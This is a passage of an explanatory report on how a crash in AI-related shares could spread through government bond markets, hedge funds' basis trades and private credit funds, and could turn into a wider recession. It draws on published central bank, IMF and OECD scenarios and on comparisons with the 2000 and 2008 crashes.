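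## How trouble could spread to government bonds and private credit

South Korea's banks suffered little damage in the July crash, partly because shareholders bore most of the losses. Bailey worried that a larger fall might spread beyond the stock market. Some hedge funds that borrow to buy shares also borrow to hold government bonds, and the insurers and pension funds that lend to AI companies also invest in private credit.

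### Why government bonds usually cushion a fall in shares

A bond pays fixed sums, so its price moves in the opposite direction to its yield. A ten-year bond's price moves by roughly 8% for each percentage point change in yield. Recessions usually push yields down because central banks cut interest rates and nervous investors want safe assets.

A pension fund with 60% of its money in shares and 40% in ten-year bonds would lose 8.8% of its value if shares fell 20% and bond yields fell by one percentage point. The fall in shares would reduce the fund's value by 12%, and the rise in bond prices would add back 3.2%. If yields rose by a point instead, the bonds would lose value too, and the total loss would be 15.2%.

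Shares and bonds tend to fall together when inflation causes the trouble. In 2022, as central banks raised interest rates quickly, US shares lost about 18% and the broad US bond market about 13%. Inflation was a concern again in 2026. In October, as US shares fell from their peak, yields on ten- and 30-year US Treasury bonds reached their highest since 2002, according to the Chinese financial news report *为削减长债标售铺路？* (财联社, 2026). Government bonds therefore gave shareholders little protection that month.

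Banks and investment funds also rely on government bonds as collateral for loans and as a quick source of cash. If buyers become scarce, a fund facing a margin call may have to sell its bonds cheaply or sell other assets.

### More debt and shorter maturities

US federal debt was approaching $40 trillion in August 2026. The part held by the public had already reached $28.3 trillion, or 96% of GDP, in the third quarter of 2024, according to a 2025 paper by the economist Anil Kashyap and his co-authors. The government will have to sell still more debt. At current auction sizes, the median forecast of the banks that deal directly with the Treasury implies a shortfall of $1.45 trillion over the 2027 and 2028 fiscal years, according to the US Treasury's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Treasury Borrowing Advisory Committee* (2026).

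Hedge funds have bought a growing share of this supply. They held about 3% of all marketable Treasury debt in late 2022 and a record of roughly 7% at the end of 2025, according to the Office of Financial Research's *Hedge Funds’ Cash Treasury Holdings Reach $2 Trillion* (2026). This connects two of the weaknesses Bailey named, because as governments borrow more, they depend more on buyers who use borrowed money.

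Shorter-term government debt shifts the risk of rising interest rates from investors to taxpayers. A 30-year bond with a 5% yield loses about 15% of its value when yields rise by one percentage point, while a one-year bill loses about 1%. But the government has to refinance the bill within a year. For every $1 trillion it refinances at a yield one percentage point higher, it pays another $10 billion a year in interest. Richter puts US bill auctions at $500–600 billion a week, so even a brief loss of buyers would matter.

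### The US Treasury's intervention in August 2026

The yield on 30-year Treasuries reached 5.34% on 18 August, its highest since 2007. *US Treasury to double sizes of some debt buyback operations* (Psaledakis, Lawder and Burns, 2026) attributes the rise to fears that the US-Israeli war with Iran would escalate and to worries about US public finances. The Treasury bought back $2 billion of long-term bonds that day, as planned, out of nearly $20 billion that investors offered, but yields still rose.

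The next day, the US Treasury announced that it would raise its purchase limit from $2 billion to at least $4 billion per operation for bonds with 10 to 30 years left to run (*Treasury Announces Increased Sizes of Nominal Long-End Liquidity Support Buybacks*, 2026). The higher limit would apply from 9 September to 4 November. The Treasury gave the purpose as "liquidity support", meaning that it wanted to make these bonds easier to sell, and did not set a ceiling for yields.

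The 30-year yield fell as low as 5.187% on the news but rose again on 20 August, according to The Irish Times' *US long-term bonds slide as Bessent intervention fails to soothe investors* (2026). The purchases were small: the US Treasury's *Tentative Schedule of Treasury Buyback Operations* (2026) listed seven and capped the first at $6 billion. Seven purchases of that size would total $42 billion, less than two 30-year auctions raise at November's size of $25 billion each.

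The Treasury also has to borrow the money it spends on buybacks, probably by selling more short-term bills, as UBS's *The Treasury’s rare intervention buys time, not a solution* points out. The buybacks therefore leave the total debt unchanged. They ease the pressure on long-term bonds but shorten the debt's average maturity, which adds to another of the weaknesses on Bailey's list.

In November the Treasury kept the $6 billion limit, three times the earlier norm. By then, the Treasury Borrowing Advisory Committee's *Report to the Secretary of the Treasury* had attributed the rise in yields since August to a stronger economy and the borrowing that went with it, disrupted energy supplies, and the Federal Reserve's first interest rate increase. All of these would raise yields in a healthy market too. High yields are expensive for governments, but sellers being unable to find buyers at a reasonable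 price would be better evidence of a fragile market.

French government bonds showed some signs of fragility. The Bank of England reported in November that hedge funds reducing their borrowing, along with political and budget worries, had contributed to a rise in French government bond yields. In Britain, the gap between buying and selling prices for government bonds stayed normal, and yields rose mainly because investors expected higher interest rates.

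### The Treasury basis trade

Hedge funds hold many of their Treasuries for the basis trade, a bet on a small gap between a bond's price and the price of a futures contract on it. A futures contract commits the seller to deliver the bond on a later date at a price agreed today. Pension funds and other asset managers like futures because buying them takes little cash up front, and their demand can push the futures price slightly too high. A hedge fund can profit from the gap as follows, ignoring fees and the interest the bonds pay.

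1. The fund buys $100 million of Treasuries.
2. It borrows $98 million of the price in the repo market, where borrowers hand over bonds as security for loans that often last only one night. At 4% a year, three months of borrowing costs $0.98 million.
3. It sells futures that commit it to deliver the bonds in three months for $101.05 million, and puts down $1 million as margin.
4. After three months it delivers the bonds, repays $98.98 million and gets its margin back. It has made $70,000.

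The fund has used $3 million of its own money, so its leverage is about 33 and it has earned 2.3% in three months. Without borrowing, it would have earned 1.05%, barely more than the 1% it could have made by lending its cash in the repo market.

The fund's own money limits how many bonds it can hold:

bonds held = own money / (repo requirement + futures margin)

Suppose a fund faces a repo requirement of 2% and a futures margin of 1%, so $3 million supports $100 million of bonds. If prices swing and both requirements double, the same $3 million supports only $50 million. The fund must then find another $3 million at once or sell half its bonds.

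The gap can also widen before it closes. If the bond falls by 1% relative to the futures contract, the fund loses $1 million, a third of its own money. It can recover the loss by holding the position until delivery, but only if its lenders keep renewing their loans.

A general rise in yields does much less harm to a basis trader, because the fund gains on its futures roughly what it loses on its bonds. Setting off an unwinding would therefore take more expensive loans, higher margin requirements or a shortage of cash, not just yields at a 24-year high. In ordinary times, the trade is also useful because it keeps bond and futures prices in line and supplies the government with buyers.

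The Federal Reserve (2026) estimated the trade at about $830 billion in September 2025, nearly double its early 2020 peak. That was 35% of hedge funds' total exposure to rising Treasury prices, according to The Star's *Basis trade fuels hedge funds’ US bond exposure* (2026). If funds put up 3%, as in the example, they supported the whole position with about $25 billion of their own money. The actual amount may be lower, because many repo lenders have asked for less than the 2% assumed in the example.

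The trade may have shrunk since then. Hedgeweek noted that by August 2026 asset managers had reduced their holdings of shorter-dated Treasury futures, which narrows the gap that hedge funds exploit. BIS's *Sizing up hedge funds' relative value trades in US Treasuries* found that the basis trade had not grown since early 2024 and that a similar trade using interest rate swaps accounted for most of the recent growth in borrowing. In the swap trade, a fund buys a Treasury bond and agrees to pay a bank a fixed rate slightly below the bond's yield, in exchange for a floating rate that roughly covers the cost of its loan. Highly leveraged trades of these two kinds made up nearly half of hedge funds' $2.4 trillion of Treasury positions in September 2025, according to Hedgeweek's *Fed paper highlights basis trade as key driver*.

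### March 2020

When the pandemic reached Europe and the United States, shares fell and Treasury prices at first rose, as investors expected. The ten-year yield dropped to about 0.5% on 9 March 2020. Over the next nine days shares kept falling, but the yield more than doubled to about 1.2% because so many investors needed cash and Treasuries were the easiest asset to sell.

Foreign investors sold about $300 billion of Treasuries that month. Dealers, mostly large banks, normally buy from sellers and hold the bonds until another investor wants them, but they ran out of capacity to hold more. Basis traders faced higher margin requirements just as bonds were falling relative to futures, and they sold too. The research the Federal Reserve cites attributes the turmoil partly to basis traders, but the rush for cash would have strained the market even without them.

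On 12 March 2020 the Federal Reserve offered up to $1.5 trillion in short-term loans. This did little to help because dealers had enough funding but lacked room for more bonds, so they took only a small part of the money. On 15 March it cut its interest rate to nearly zero and promised to buy at least $500 billion of Treasuries. It removed the limit on 23 March, and its purchases peaked at about $75 billion a day. The European Central Bank announced a €750 billion programme on 18 March. The Bank of England announced £200 billion of purchases the next day, three days after Bailey became governor. Trading conditions then improved.

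Inflation was low in 2020, so central banks could create money to buy bonds without working against their other goals. In late 2026 the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates, and large bond purchases would have worked against that. A central bank can briefly buy bonds while raising rates, as the Bank of England did in autumn 2022. British pension funds that had borrowed against government bonds had to sell them, and the Bank bought £19.3 billion of bonds. It had sold them all by early 2023.

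### How a loss on shares becomes a sale of bonds

A hedge fund with $10 billion of its own money might own $20 billion of shares and hold $100 billion of Treasuries in the basis trade. If its lenders required it to put up 30% of the value of the shares ($6 billion) and 3% of the value of the bonds ($3 billion), it would have $1 billion to spare.

AI companies disappoint investors, and the shares the fund holds fall by 15%. The fund loses $3 billion and has $7 billion left. It must now hold $5.1 billion against its shares, which are worth $17 billion, and still needs $3 billion against its bonds. It is $1.1 billion short, although nothing has happened in the bond market.

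The fund could raise the money by selling $3.7 billion of shares or $37 billion of Treasuries. The bond sale has to be ten times as large because each dollar of bonds ties up only a tenth as much of the fund's own money as a dollar of shares. The manager might still prefer to sell Treasuries, because selling shares into a falling market locks in heavy losses, while the Treasury market can usually absorb large orders. If many funds make the same choice on the same day, dealers could again run out of capacity to buy, which is the contagion route Bailey described.

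Many hedge funds have some protection because they keep spare cash, borrow for longer than overnight and limit how quickly investors can withdraw money. The fund in the example wouldn't have to sell anything if it had $2.1 billion to spare instead of $1 billion.

April 2025 offers a partial test of whether losses on shares can spread to government bonds. US shares fell sharply after the government announced new tariffs. Treasuries usually gain value when shares fall, which cushions investors' losses, but this time they lost value, and the ten-year yield rose by about half a percentage point in a week. BIS traced hedge funds' forced reductions in their Treasury holdings to the swap trade. But the tariffs gave investors separate reasons to sell shares and bonds, so the fact that both fell does not prove that losses on shares caused the bond sales. The Treasury market recovered without emergency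 purchases by the Federal Reserve, after the US government suspended many of the tariffs.

To measure the danger, regulators would need to know how many funds hold positions in both shares and government bonds. The largest US-reporting hedge funds had a record $12.6 trillion of gross assets in the first quarter of 2026, according to American Action Forum's *Hedge Funds in the Treasury Market*, but regulators can't tell from that total which funds would have to sell bonds after a loss on shares. Wood (2026) reported in *FSB may need help on hedge fund blindspots* that restrictions on sharing data were hampering efforts to deal with threats in government bond markets. A regulator may therefore see a fund's position in the market it oversees without seeing the losses that could force the fund to sell.

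### Private credit's ties to banks

Private credit funds often lend to companies too small or too indebted to sell bonds, and many of the funds borrow from banks. Moody's estimated in 2025 that US banks had lent almost $300 billion to private credit providers. A bank may also lend directly to companies that the funds lend to, so if one of those companies fails, the bank can lose money on both its loan to the company and its loan to the fund.

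The bankruptcy of Tricolor, a US company that made car loans to people with poor credit, showed how losses on lending outside the banking system can reach banks. When Tricolor failed in September 2025, JPMorgan, the largest US bank, lost $170 million. Prosecutors allege that Tricolor's managers had pledged the same car loans to more than one lender. JPMorgan could easily afford the loss, but the case was troubling because it suggested that even a large, experienced bank could misjudge the collateral for its loans.

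### One withdrawal request

Liquidity mismatch matters most in funds sold to wealthy individuals, which typically let investors withdraw up to 5% of the fund's value in total each quarter. Suppose such a fund has raised $10 billion from investors and borrowed $8 billion from banks. It has lent out $17.5 billion and keeps $0.5 billion in cash.

An investor with $100,000 in the fund reads about a bankruptcy and asks for all of it back. Others do the same, and requests reach $1 billion, or 10% of the fund. The manager applies the 5% limit and pays everyone half of what they asked for, so the investor gets $50,000 and has to apply again next quarter for the rest. The payouts total $500 million and use up the fund's cash.

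If requests stay high, the fund needs another $475 million three months later. In good times that is easy. Loans that last five years bring in about $875 million a quarter as borrowers repay, and new investors bring in more. In a slump, borrowers ask for extra time and new investors stay away. The manager then has three choices:

- draw on a bank credit line, which raises the fund's leverage and the bank's exposure;
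- sell loans, perhaps at 90% of their stated value, which would mean selling $528 million of them and taking a loss of $53 million;
- suspend withdrawals, which protects the fund but may alarm investors in similar ones.

The limit can also increase requests, because an investor who wants $50,000 and expects to receive half of any request has a reason to ask for $100,000.

### Opacity

Private loans rarely trade, so managers estimate their value, usually with the help of outside valuation firms. If the loans in the example are worth 5% less than stated, the fund has overstated its assets by $875 million. Investors who cash out at the stated value are then overpaid at the expense of those who stay. So investors who suspect an error have a reason to leave early, even if they think most of the loans are sound.

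Bailey warned of this loss of confidence in April and announced that the FSB was preparing work on private credit, according to the press release that Mondo Visione carried. Better information could help sound funds keep their investors, but it might also speed up withdrawals from weak ones.

### The withdrawals of 2026

In February 2026 Blue Owl, the investment firm in Meta's Louisiana venture, ended quarterly withdrawals from one of its funds and said it would return investors' money as it sold assets. It sold $1.4 billion of loans from three funds at 99.7% of face value, so those loans, at least, were not badly overvalued.

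Investors in BlackRock's HPS Corporate Lending Fund asked to withdraw about $1.2 billion in the first quarter, or 9.3% of the fund's value. The fund applied its 5% withdrawal limit and paid about $620 million. Blackstone's largest private credit fund received requests for 7.9% of its value and paid all of them. It raised its limit to 7%, and Blackstone and its employees put in about $400 million to cover the rest.

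These funds did not have to sell large amounts of loans at distressed prices, which supports the argument that withdrawal limits slow a run. With withdrawals capped at 5% a quarter, investors would need about three and a half years to take out half of a fund's money. Much of the rest of private credit faces no run, because pension funds and insurers commit their money for years and can't ask for it back early. But investors who need cash and can't get it from a credit fund may sell shares or government bonds instead.

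### Low leverage and stronger banks

Many credit funds borrow little or nothing. The kind of US credit fund sold to individuals can't legally hold more than about $3 of assets for each dollar of investors' money, and most hold closer to $2. Large US investment banks held around $30 for each dollar of shareholders' money before the 2008 crisis. A fund that holds $2 could lose 20% of the value of its loans and still have 60% of its investors' money left. This is a strong reason to doubt comparisons with 2008, although the companies that borrow from the funds often have heavy debts.

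Banks can also absorb losses much better than they could in early 2009. Since then, the main measure of capital at large US banks, shareholders' money as a share of assets weighted by risk, has risen from about 5% to about 13%. A 10% loss on the $300 billion that banks had lent to private credit providers would be $30 billion, about a ninth of the roughly $268 billion that US banks earned in 2024. A loss of that size would hurt a few banks but wouldn't threaten the banking system.

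Bank capital does less to protect the government bond market. US banks were also well capitalised in March 2020, but their dealers could not absorb all the Treasuries investors wanted to sell. Capital keeps a bank from failing, but the bank can still tighten its terms for lending to hedge funds or refuse to buy bonds in a panic.

### Would several weaknesses give way together?

Bailey's main warning was that one large shock, or several at once, could trigger multiple vulnerabilities together. This could happen through shared owners and lenders, or through interest rates. A jump in bond yields lowers the value of AI shares and makes government debt more expensive to refinance. It often comes with higher short-term rates, which hurt private credit borrowers because most of them pay a floating rate. If a company's debt is six times its annual earnings, a rise in its interest rate from 9% to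 11% increases its interest payments from 54% to 66% of those earnings.

Credit funds also lend against AI companies' data centres, so disappointing demand for AI could reduce share prices and the value of private loans at the same time. But software companies are among private credit's largest borrowers, and investors' fear that AI would take away these companies' customers contributed to the withdrawals in early 2026. If AI disappoints, some of those borrowers will be safer. Software shares rose in July while AI hardware shares fell. A fall in AI shares would probably hurt some credit funds and help others.

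In its November report, the Bank of England judged that AI companies' complex and circular financing was deepening connections across the financial system, and that the risk of several vulnerabilities causing problems at the same time had grown. But it also found that spillovers between markets had been limited and the British financial system had been resilient, despite big swings in AI shares and government bonds since July.

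The link between leveraged funds and government bonds has the strongest evidence, from March 2020, April 2025 and the French bond market in 2026. Losses on shares could plausibly lead to sales of bonds, but this earlier step is harder to document. Private credit's role in a wider crisis is the least tested, since most of its growth came after 2008 and it has not yet been through a long recession.

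## How a market fall could become a global downturn

Bailey's warning was about markets. Explanations of how a fall in share prices could cause a recession come mostly from the IMF, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, a policy body of mostly rich countries), central banks and academic economists. They describe three main channels: households spend less when their shares lose value, companies cut their investment in AI, and lenders tighten credit.

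The world economy was growing steadily in late 2026 but relied heavily on AI spending. Lawder (2026) reported in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* that the IMF expected growth of 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, even with oil above $100 a barrel, because AI investment was offsetting the energy shock. The IMF had already assumed that the boom in AI demand would moderate, according to Kurtenbach (2026) in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*. A gentle slowdown in AI spending would therefore not be enough to lower the forecast.

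### Households spend less

People who lose money on shares tend to save more and spend less, especially if they were relying on those shares for retirement. The effect on the economy depends on three numbers:

fall in yearly spending = value of shares owned × fall in price × spending cut per dollar lost

For example, if an economy produces $30 trillion a year and its households own $50 trillion of shares, a 20% fall in share prices would cost those households $10 trillion. If they cut their yearly spending by three cents for every dollar lost, spending would fall by $300 billion, or 1% of annual output.

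The figure of three cents is close to the best US estimate, which is that each extra dollar of share wealth raises spending by 3.2 cents a year. That estimate comes from *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (2021), in which Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek compared US counties whose residents owned many shares with counties whose residents owned few. When share prices rose nationally, employment and pay grew faster in the counties where residents owned more shares. The extra jobs were in businesses that serve local customers, such as restaurants, and not in those that sell mainly elsewhere, which suggests that shareholders' spending was the cause.

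US shares were worth 226% of the country's annual output in January 2026, up from 132% in 2001, according to the IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026). The ratio had probably changed little by December, because share prices had risen by about 7% over the year and output in dollars had grown nearly as fast. Foreign investors own roughly a fifth of US shares, so American households hold shares worth about 180% of output, including those in their pensions. If share prices fell by 20%, households would lose 36% of a year's output. If they cut spending by 3.2 cents for each dollar lost, their spending would fall by about 1.2% of output, compared with 0.7% by the same calculation for 2001.

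A bigger crash would do proportionately more harm. Gita Gopinath, the IMF's former second-in-command, estimated in *The Economist* in October 2025 that a fall as large as the dot-com crash would cost American households more than $20 trillion and cut US growth by about two percentage points through lower consumption. If households spend 3.2 cents less for each dollar of wealth they lose, a $20 trillion loss would reduce spending by $640 billion, which is also about 2% of US output.

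These estimates are averages, but the effect on spending depends on who loses the money. The richest 10% of US households own nearly 90% of household-owned shares, and they can absorb large losses without changing how they live. *Stock Market Returns and Consumption* (2020), a study of Swedish records by Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Kaveh Majlesi, found that the wealthiest 30% of households changed their spending by about 3 cents for each dollar gained or lost on paper, while the poorer half changed theirs by 23 cents. A crash in shares popular with small investors, like South Korea's in July, could therefore reduce spending by more than the average suggests.

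Households take a year or two to adjust their spending, so a fall in share prices has to last before it does much damage. The US economy avoided a recession after the brief fall of April 2025.

The eventual effect is also larger than the direct loss of spending, because restaurants with fewer customers cut jobs, and the people who lose those jobs then spend less. Chodorow-Reich and his co-authors estimated that a 20% rise in share prices would increase Americans' total pay by at least 1.7% within two years if the Federal Reserve did nothing to offset it. A 20% fall could plausibly reduce pay by a similar amount.

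However, households are unlikely to cause a banking crisis. The IMF noted in October that their debt burdens had fallen in recent years and their net worth had risen, according to 后 (2026) in *IMF：全球金融稳定面临三大风险，主权债收益率急剧上升*. The IMF still expected a fall in house or share prices to hold back consumption and hurt low-income households disproportionately. Since these households own few shares, a stock market crash would probably harm them mostly through lost jobs.

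### Companies cut AI investment

A lower share price makes it more expensive for a company to raise money by selling stock, and lenders may also charge higher interest. If the price fell because AI revenue disappointed, the company also has less reason to build AI infrastructure. The OECD warned in December that weaker earnings could lead companies to delay or shelve planned AI infrastructure, as Yicai's *全球经济面临哪些AI风险？* (2026) reported.

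How much the US economy would lose depends on how much AI investment has been adding to growth, and estimates for 2025 vary widely. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of the year. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributed about 39% of growth over the first nine months to AI-related investment. Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, called AI's contribution to growth that year "basically zero".

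Imports explain much of the disagreement. National statisticians calculate output as

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

If a US data centre costs $100 million, including $60 million of servers and chips from Asia, it adds $100 million to investment and $60 million to imports. US GDP therefore rises by only $40 million. Furman and the St. Louis Fed counted the full investment, while Hatzius subtracted the imports.

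Hatzius's method is better for judging how much US output would fall if companies stopped building, because cancelling an order for a Korean chip does not reduce US production. AI's true share of US growth in 2025 was therefore probably far below 92% and even well below 39%. Furman's figure was high partly because the rest of the economy had barely grown. He suggested that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower, and other industries might have made up about half of the lost growth.

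Subtracting imports makes no difference for the world as a whole, because every import is another country's export. The four largest exporters of AI hardware, South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand, beat the IMF's growth forecasts by an average of 4.4 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026). The rest of the world fell short by 0.3 points.

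Investment adds to growth only when it rises from one year to the next. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to $330 billion more in 2026 than in 2025. If they spent all of that increase in the United States and half of it went on imports, it would add $165 billion to US output, or about 0.55% of a $30 trillion economy. If the companies kept spending at the 2026 level in 2027, they would add nothing to growth that year, even if they cancelled no projects. If they cut spending back to the 2025 level, they would subtract about 0.55 percentage points from growth, and US growth would be about 1.1 points lower than in 2026.

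The planned spending is much larger than that. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the United States will spend more than $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032, an average of 3.6% of GDP a year, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026). Companies have not yet ordered most of this, so they could cancel it cheaply. Projects already under way are harder to stop because companies have signed leases and purchase contracts, so a fall in investment would be spread over several years.

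Investment could also fall if AI works well. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (April 2026) said that stronger competition might reduce AI companies' profit margins even if the technology made other businesses more productive. Shareholders would lose money and building would slow, but customers would get cheaper AI. Georgieva (2026), the head of the IMF, wrote in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* that AI could raise world growth by about half a percentage point a year over the next decade. If most of that gain survived a crash, the downturn would probably be shorter.

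Estimates of AI investment are rough because national accounts have no category for it. Economists instead add up spending on computers, software and data centres, some of which companies would have bought anyway.

### Lenders tighten credit

Losses on AI companies' debt could make loans scarcer for businesses unrelated to AI. A bank with $13 of capital for every $100 of loans has a capital ratio of 13%. If it loses $1 on a data-centre loan and wants to restore that ratio without raising new capital, its remaining $12 can support only about $92 of loans, nearly $8 less than before. Banks with spare capital can avoid this reduction, and profitable banks can rebuild their capital from earnings.

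Credit can also tighten before anyone has lost money. Lenders who are unsure which borrowers depend on AI may charge all of them more. Some AI companies borrow against their chips, so falling chip prices would reduce how much they could borrow just when they needed cash.

The best evidence of the damage to employment comes from 2008. In *The Employment Effects of Credit Market Disruptions* (2014), Chodorow-Reich compared companies that had borrowed from healthy banks with similar ones whose banks were in trouble. Companies with weak lenders cut more jobs and were less likely to get new loans. He concluded that the withdrawal of credit explained between a third and a half of the jobs lost at small and medium-sized companies in his sample in the year after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed.

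This finding can't be applied directly to an AI crash, since banks now have far more capital than they did in 2008. The IMF tested banks worldwide against a scenario combining higher energy prices, inflation and bond yields with an AI-led fall in markets. Most withstood the scenario, according to 后, but a sizeable group proved vulnerable. 耿 and 刘 (2026) reported in *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险* that the IMF separately warned that financial weaknesses could amplify a shock until it damaged the supply of credit.

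Lending to nonbanks is the least certain of the three channels. In her March 2026 speech *Reflections on Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook said that large US banks' credit commitments to nonbanks had grown by about 9% a year over the past decade, roughly three times as fast as their ordinary business lending. The Federal Reserve's tests of individual banks do not model second-round effects, such as funds selling assets to reduce their leverage after a loss. This credit channel could therefore have the smallest effect of the three or, if several large lenders got into trouble together, easily the largest.

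### Published scenarios of an AI crash

Economists at the IMF, the OECD and Bloomberg have estimated how much an AI crash would reduce world output through some of these channels combined.

| Scenario | What goes wrong | Effect on the world economy |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, October 2025 | AI shares fall moderately and borrowing becomes harder | 0.4 points off growth |
| IMF, October 2026 | AI or its profits disappoint, shares plunge, US investment and Asian exports fall | Up to 1.3 points off growth in 2028 |
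| OECD, December 2026 | Energy prices stay high, shares fall further worldwide, investors demand more reward for risk | 0.7 points off growth in 2027 and 0.6 in 2028 |
| Bloomberg, December 2026 | US shares fall 20%, companies' borrowing costs rise, data-centre investment pauses | 1.3% off GDP in the first year, about $1.6 trillion |

The crash is one of three possible paths for AI that the IMF published in October 2026. In the best one, businesses adopt AI widely, and higher productivity brings strong growth with little inflation. In another, AI succeeds but chipmakers cannot keep up with demand, so inflation and interest rates rise and growth weakens before the benefits arrive. The crash scenario includes a weaker dollar as well as the losses in the table. According to 凤凰网, the IMF stressed that this scenario was not a forecast and did not say which path was most likely.

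The scenarios are hard to compare because they combine different shocks. The News International's *OECD flags two major threats to the world’s economy* (2026) reported that the OECD added an AI crash to persistently high energy prices. The OECD's 0.7 points therefore cannot all be due to AI. Bloomberg's scenario is the easiest to interpret because it specifies a 20% fall in US shares. Ana Galvao of Bloomberg told Yicai that US growth would nearly stop in that case and that losses could be larger if banks could not operate normally.

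Even the worst IMF scenario is much milder than 2008. The OECD expected the world economy to grow by 3.3% in 2028, and taking 1.3 points off that leaves about 2%. The world's population is growing by a little under 1% a year, so output per person would still rise, although many countries could be in recession.

That conclusion depends on the quality of the models behind it. Cook admitted that economic models cannot yet capture the full complexity of the financial system. She also said that an AI disappointment would have no historical precedent, since it is hard to know whether any earlier technology boom is comparable. Forced selling and a sudden loss of confidence among lenders did much of the damage in 2008, and they are among the hardest effects to quantify. The published losses are therefore better read as estimates for a crash that the financial system handles fairly well.

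### Why 2008 was so much worse than 2000

US shares fell by about half in both of the last two big crashes, but the recessions that followed were very different.

| | Dot-com crash | Financial crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the S&P 500 | 49% (2000–02) | 57% (2007–09) |
| What had been overpriced | Technology and telecom shares | Houses and mortgage investments |
| Fall in US output | About 0.3% | About 4% |
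| Peak US unemployment | 6.3% | 10% |
| World growth in the worst year | About 2.5% | Slightly below zero |

In *Leveraged Bubbles* (2015), Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor looked for the reason in records from 17 countries going back to 1870. They counted an episode as a bubble if inflation-adjusted share or house prices rose well above trend and then fell by more than 15% within three years. They split the bubbles by whether bank lending had been growing unusually fast relative to the economy, then compared the recessions that followed.

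Share-price bubbles without a credit boom were followed by recessions not much worse than ordinary ones. When lending had also boomed, the recessions were deeper and the recoveries slower. Housing bubbles financed by credit did the most damage.

Debt matters so much because it determines who bears the loss. Atif Mian and Amir Sufi point out in *House of Debt* (2014) that American households lost about $5 trillion in the dot-com crash, roughly as much as they later lost on their homes. Wealthy people with little debt bore most of the dot-com loss, while the housing loss fell heavily on families with mortgages. A family with a $200,000 house and a $160,000 mortgage loses its entire $40,000 stake if the price drops 20%, and the bank may bear any further loss.

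### Which crash would an AI bust resemble?

Most of what investors could lose on AI is in shares, which makes the dot-com crash of 2000 a closer comparison than the 2008 crisis. A 20% fall in the US stock market would wipe out roughly $14 trillion in share value, equal to about 45% of annual US output. The hyperscalers' recorded debt and lease obligations are far smaller, at about $770 billion. American homeowners are also borrowing far less to buy AI shares than they borrowed to buy houses before 2008.

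But the part of the boom financed by debt is growing quickly. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) reviewed 14 circular financing deals made since 2023 and found about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, so more than two-thirds of the money was borrowed. Georgieva wrote that the hyperscalers' share of bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings had risen more than tenfold in two years.

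If lenders lost 30% of the $650 billion, their loss would be $195 billion. That is less than US banks earned in 2024, and less than a tenth of the IMF's 2010 estimate of $2.2 trillion for banks' worldwide losses in the financial crisis. Insurers, pension funds and credit funds would bear much of the loss, and unlike banks, they do not have depositors who can withdraw their money overnight.

Telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay cables during the dot-com boom, and one of them, WorldCom, went bankrupt in 2002 with more than $100 billion of assets. Bondholders took large losses, but the US recession had already ended and the banking system survived. An AI crash with similar losses for bondholders would resemble the telecom bust more than the 2008 financial crisis.

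Jordà, Schularick and Taylor measured credit by bank loans, so their results are less reassuring than they seem. Companies could borrow heavily through bonds and private credit without a credit boom appearing in such data. Banks are still exposed to some of that debt because they lend to private credit funds.

A later paper, *Predictable Financial Crises* (2022) by Robin Greenwood, Samuel Hanson, Andrei Shleifer and Jakob Ahm Sørensen, used a test that fits the AI boom more closely. It looked separately at business borrowing combined with share prices and at household borrowing combined with house prices. When borrowing and prices had both been rising fast in either sector, a country had about a 40% chance of a financial crisis within three years, compared with 7% in normal times. To put the United States at that higher risk, borrowing would have to boom across companies in general, so a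 boom confined to a handful of hyperscalers and developers might not be enough.

The most likely outcome of a large AI crash is a recession like the one after the dot-com boom, but deeper. Banks are in better condition than in 2008. However, shares are worth about 1.7 times as much relative to US output as they were in 2001, so the same percentage fall would reduce household spending more.

### How much room is there for a rescue?

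The 2001 recession was mild partly because the US authorities could respond quickly. The Federal Reserve cut its interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% that year. The government had been running a budget surplus, and debt held by the public was about a third of GDP, so it could afford to cut taxes.

Inflation would make a repeat harder. The IMF expected prices worldwide to rise by 4.7% in 2026 and 4.1% in 2027, as Kurtenbach reported, and the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates. The OECD expected the Fed to raise rates by a quarter of a percentage point in December and again in early 2027, according to Yicai.

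How much inflation limits central banks' response depends on what causes the crash. If AI revenue disappoints, people and companies spend less, inflation falls, and central banks can cut interest rates, which are well above zero. If expensive oil and rising bond yields bring share prices down, central banks would have to choose between supporting the economy and controlling inflation. This makes the OECD's scenario of high energy prices and a crash more worrying than its modest loss of output suggests. The weaker dollar in the IMF's crash scenario would also make US imports more expensive, although lower demand would probably outweigh the effect on inflation.

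US government debt held by the public is close to 100% of GDP, and the budget deficit was already about 6% of GDP in 2025. Between 2000 and 2003, the budget went from a surplus of more than 2% of GDP to a deficit of more than 3%, as the recession, falling share prices and tax cuts reduced revenue. A swing that large today would take the deficit to more than 11% of GDP.

Other governments also have less room to act. 财联社 reported in December that, according to the OECD, public finances and household savings were being used up as protection against shocks. The Bank for International Settlements argued in *Progress and peril* that price stability, sound public finances and a robust financial system support one another, because discipline in one area gives policymakers more room to act in the others.

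Public debt is probably a weaker limit than inflation, at least for the United States. Its government owed the public about 79% of GDP before the pandemic and still borrowed trillions of dollars in 2020. But the Federal Reserve's bond purchases helped it do so, and if inflation ruled those out, investors might demand higher yields to lend so much.

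## How a fall could cross borders

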